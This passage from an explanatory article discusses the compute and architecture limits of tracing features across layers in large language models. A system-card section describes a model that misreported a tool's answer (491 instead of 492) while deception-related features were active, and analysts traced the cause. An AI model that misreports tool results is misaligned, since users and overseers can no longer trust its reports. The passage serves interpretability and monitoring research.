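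A third difficulty is storing the training data. A CLT learns from the activity at every layer on hundreds of millions of tokens. *Activation caching* saves that activity to disk so that the original model doesn't have to run again each time training uses the same text. For 300 million tokens run through Llama 3.2 1B, the cache would take about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 terabytes by storing each number in a single byte and compressing the result. The rounding introduces a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so the CLT learns from a slightly distorted version of the model's activity. The cache grows in proportion to both depth and width, so the same text would need about 250 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, even after compression.

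The Google team also saved training time by building multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. Joining these dictionaries produced many copies of the same concept, so the team went through the layers in order and, each time they chose a feature, ruled out the most similar feature in each later layer. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. They then started training with many active features and gradually reduced the number over 50,000 steps.

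In a crosscoder trained this way, the decoder vectors stayed fairly similar to their starting values. The team takes this as a sign that single-layer features are a good approximation to the features of a multi-layer dictionary. It could also mean that training settled on a solution close to where it started, even though there was a better one further away.

### What researchers have built

*Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, shows how the resources that CLTs require limit what researchers can use. It has CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger ones, the closest substitute is a weakly causal crosscoder that covers four layers, which in the 27-billion-parameter model are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. The crosscoder can show that a feature is present at both layer 16 and layer 31, but not what the 14 layers in between did to it. It would miss an intermediate result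 that appears at layer 20 and is gone by layer 30.

Draye and colleagues trained their CLT in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 processor-hours, using their CLT-Forge library, published in March 2026. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the hypothetical CLT for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 465,000 processor-hours, and a larger dictionary would probably also need more training text. Most universities could not provide that much computing time, but a company that trains models of this size could. Draye and colleagues list the resources needed to train and analyse CLTs among the main limits of their work, and call for designs that use less memory and computation.

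Zhuo and colleagues trained a CLT for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, the deepest model of publicly known depth among those with CLTs described here. A full CLT for that model has 666 decoders, about a twelfth as many as one for Llama 3.1 405B would have. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 may be deeper, but Anthropic has not published their layer counts.

Once the transcoders exist, drawing a graph takes little time. With PLTs for Qwen 3 models, Hanna and Ameisen could draw one in a few seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters. To save memory, they traced back from only the 7,500 most influential features. A limit like this covers a smaller share of the features as models get deeper. If a 100-layer model had 50 active PLT features per layer for each token, a 30-token prompt would have 150,000 of them, and the graph could trace back from only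 5%.

### Use in system cards

The largest model with a published attribution graph is probably Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's *system card*, a February 2026 report on its safety tests, Anthropic used graphs to investigate a few cases of worrying behaviour. Anthropic based these graphs on weakly causal crosscoders instead of CLTs, but did not say how many layers the crosscoders covered.

In one case, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model's reply gave the tool's result as 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was deliberately deceiving the user. The graph contained two competing routes. One attended to the tool's result and promoted an answer ending in 92. The other, which prevailed, attended to an earlier point in the prompt, where the model had already computed the answer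 while processing the question, and promoted an answer ending in 91.

Anthropic concluded that the wrong report came from this earlier computation, not from an intention to deceive. However, features for deception and mistakes became active after the model wrote 491, which suggests that it then represented its own report as false.

Tracing is meant to answer this kind of question, since the model's output and a list of active features are both consistent with deliberate deception. But the evidence for the two routes is weaker than in the Dallas example, because Anthropic does not describe suppressing either route to see whether the answer changed, and gives no replacement or completeness score for the graph.

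For broader monitoring, Anthropic used an SAE trained on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its later evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the evaluation also used an SAE at about that depth, and used gradients to find the features that affected the output. A single-layer SAE needs only one decoder however deep the model is, but it can't show how a feature arose over the preceding layers.

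### Models with several residual streams

DeepSeek V4's parallel residual streams follow a design called *hyper-connections*. Hy4 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash also use it, with four streams each.

A transcoder can work much as before, because each MLP still receives one vector and produces one vector. The difference is in how strongly an early feature reaches a later one. If A, B and C again combine, mix and distribute the streams, with subscripts for the layer, the output of layer i reaches layer j multiplied by

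g = A_j B_(j−1) … B_(i+1) C_i

This is a single number. Again ignoring normalization, the direct contribution of a feature in layer i to the input of a feature in layer j becomes g · z_i · (d_i · e_j).

Suppose layer 10 writes to two streams with weights 1 and 0.2, and the layers between 10 and 40 don't mix them. If layer 40 reads them with weights 0.9 and 0.1, g is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. If it reads them with weights 0.1 and 0.9, g is only 0.28, although the virtual weight between the two features hasn't changed. In real models these weights depend on the token. Researchers could freeze them for one prompt, as they do with attention, but the graph would then not explain why the model combined the streams as it did.

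Methods that read the residual stream directly have to change more. In a 78-layer model with four streams, a crosscoder that covers every stream would need 312 decoder vectors per feature instead of 78.

The streams may be less separate than the design allows. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied small language models with four streams. After the first few layers, the streams hardly mixed. Each layer took most of its input from one dominant stream and wrote most of its output back to it. Preventing mixing in five of every six places where it could occur slightly reduced the medium-sized model's prediction error on its usual kind of text. The large model's error stayed almost the same, though it rose on one other collection of text.

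They also trained crosscoders on the four streams at each of six layers and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to the dominant stream. This stream's vectors were also much longer than the others', and reconstructing longer vectors usually takes longer decoder vectors, so the result may partly reflect vector length rather than how much information the stream contains.

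If large models behave the same way, researchers could study the dominant stream almost as if it were an ordinary residual stream. But developers have a reason to prevent this pattern. The streams start as identical copies, and Alimaskina and colleagues found that scaling each copy slightly differently made the streams more equal in size and improved predictions. A model trained with this change may spread its features more evenly across the streams, which would make its computation harder to trace.

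### Layers that choose what to read

The Attention Residuals in Kimi K3 weight the outputs of earlier layers instead of simply adding them. To limit the number of weights, K3 divides its layers into eight blocks. Outputs are still added within a block, and later layers weight each block's total.

These weights could help with tracing. If a layer gives almost no weight to the second block, features in that block can't have much direct effect on it, so a researcher can ignore those connections. A layer can also read an early block at full strength, which might reduce the need for amplification chains like the one for Copenhagen. But a large weight doesn't identify which of the block's features the layer uses, and researchers also have to explain the weight itself.

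Some models restrict what attention can read. In the larger of Google's two Gemma 4 edge models, the first 24 of 42 layers produce the keys and values (the information that heads copy) for all the layers. Later layers can still attend to other positions, but they can read only what the model had computed there by about layer 24. Nothing a later layer adds at one token can reach another token during the same pass, so researchers can leave many possible chains out of their search.

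Other models run some layers more than once. GLM-5.4, announced in November 2026, has 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, so each token goes through 106 steps. One transcoder could in principle serve both passes through a layer, because the weights are the same, but it would have to be trained on inputs from both. A graph would still need separate nodes for each pass, since a feature active on the first pass could help activate the same feature on the second. If a CLT treated the two passes as separate layers, it would need 5,671 decoders instead of 3,081.

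Many new models also replace most of their attention layers with mechanisms that keep a running memory of the text. Kimi K3 does this in 69 of its 93 layers. These layers have no ordinary attention pattern to freeze. Researchers could instead freeze the quantities that control what enters and leaves the memory, which would make its output a linear function of the information stored. The graph would again show what a layer copied but not why.
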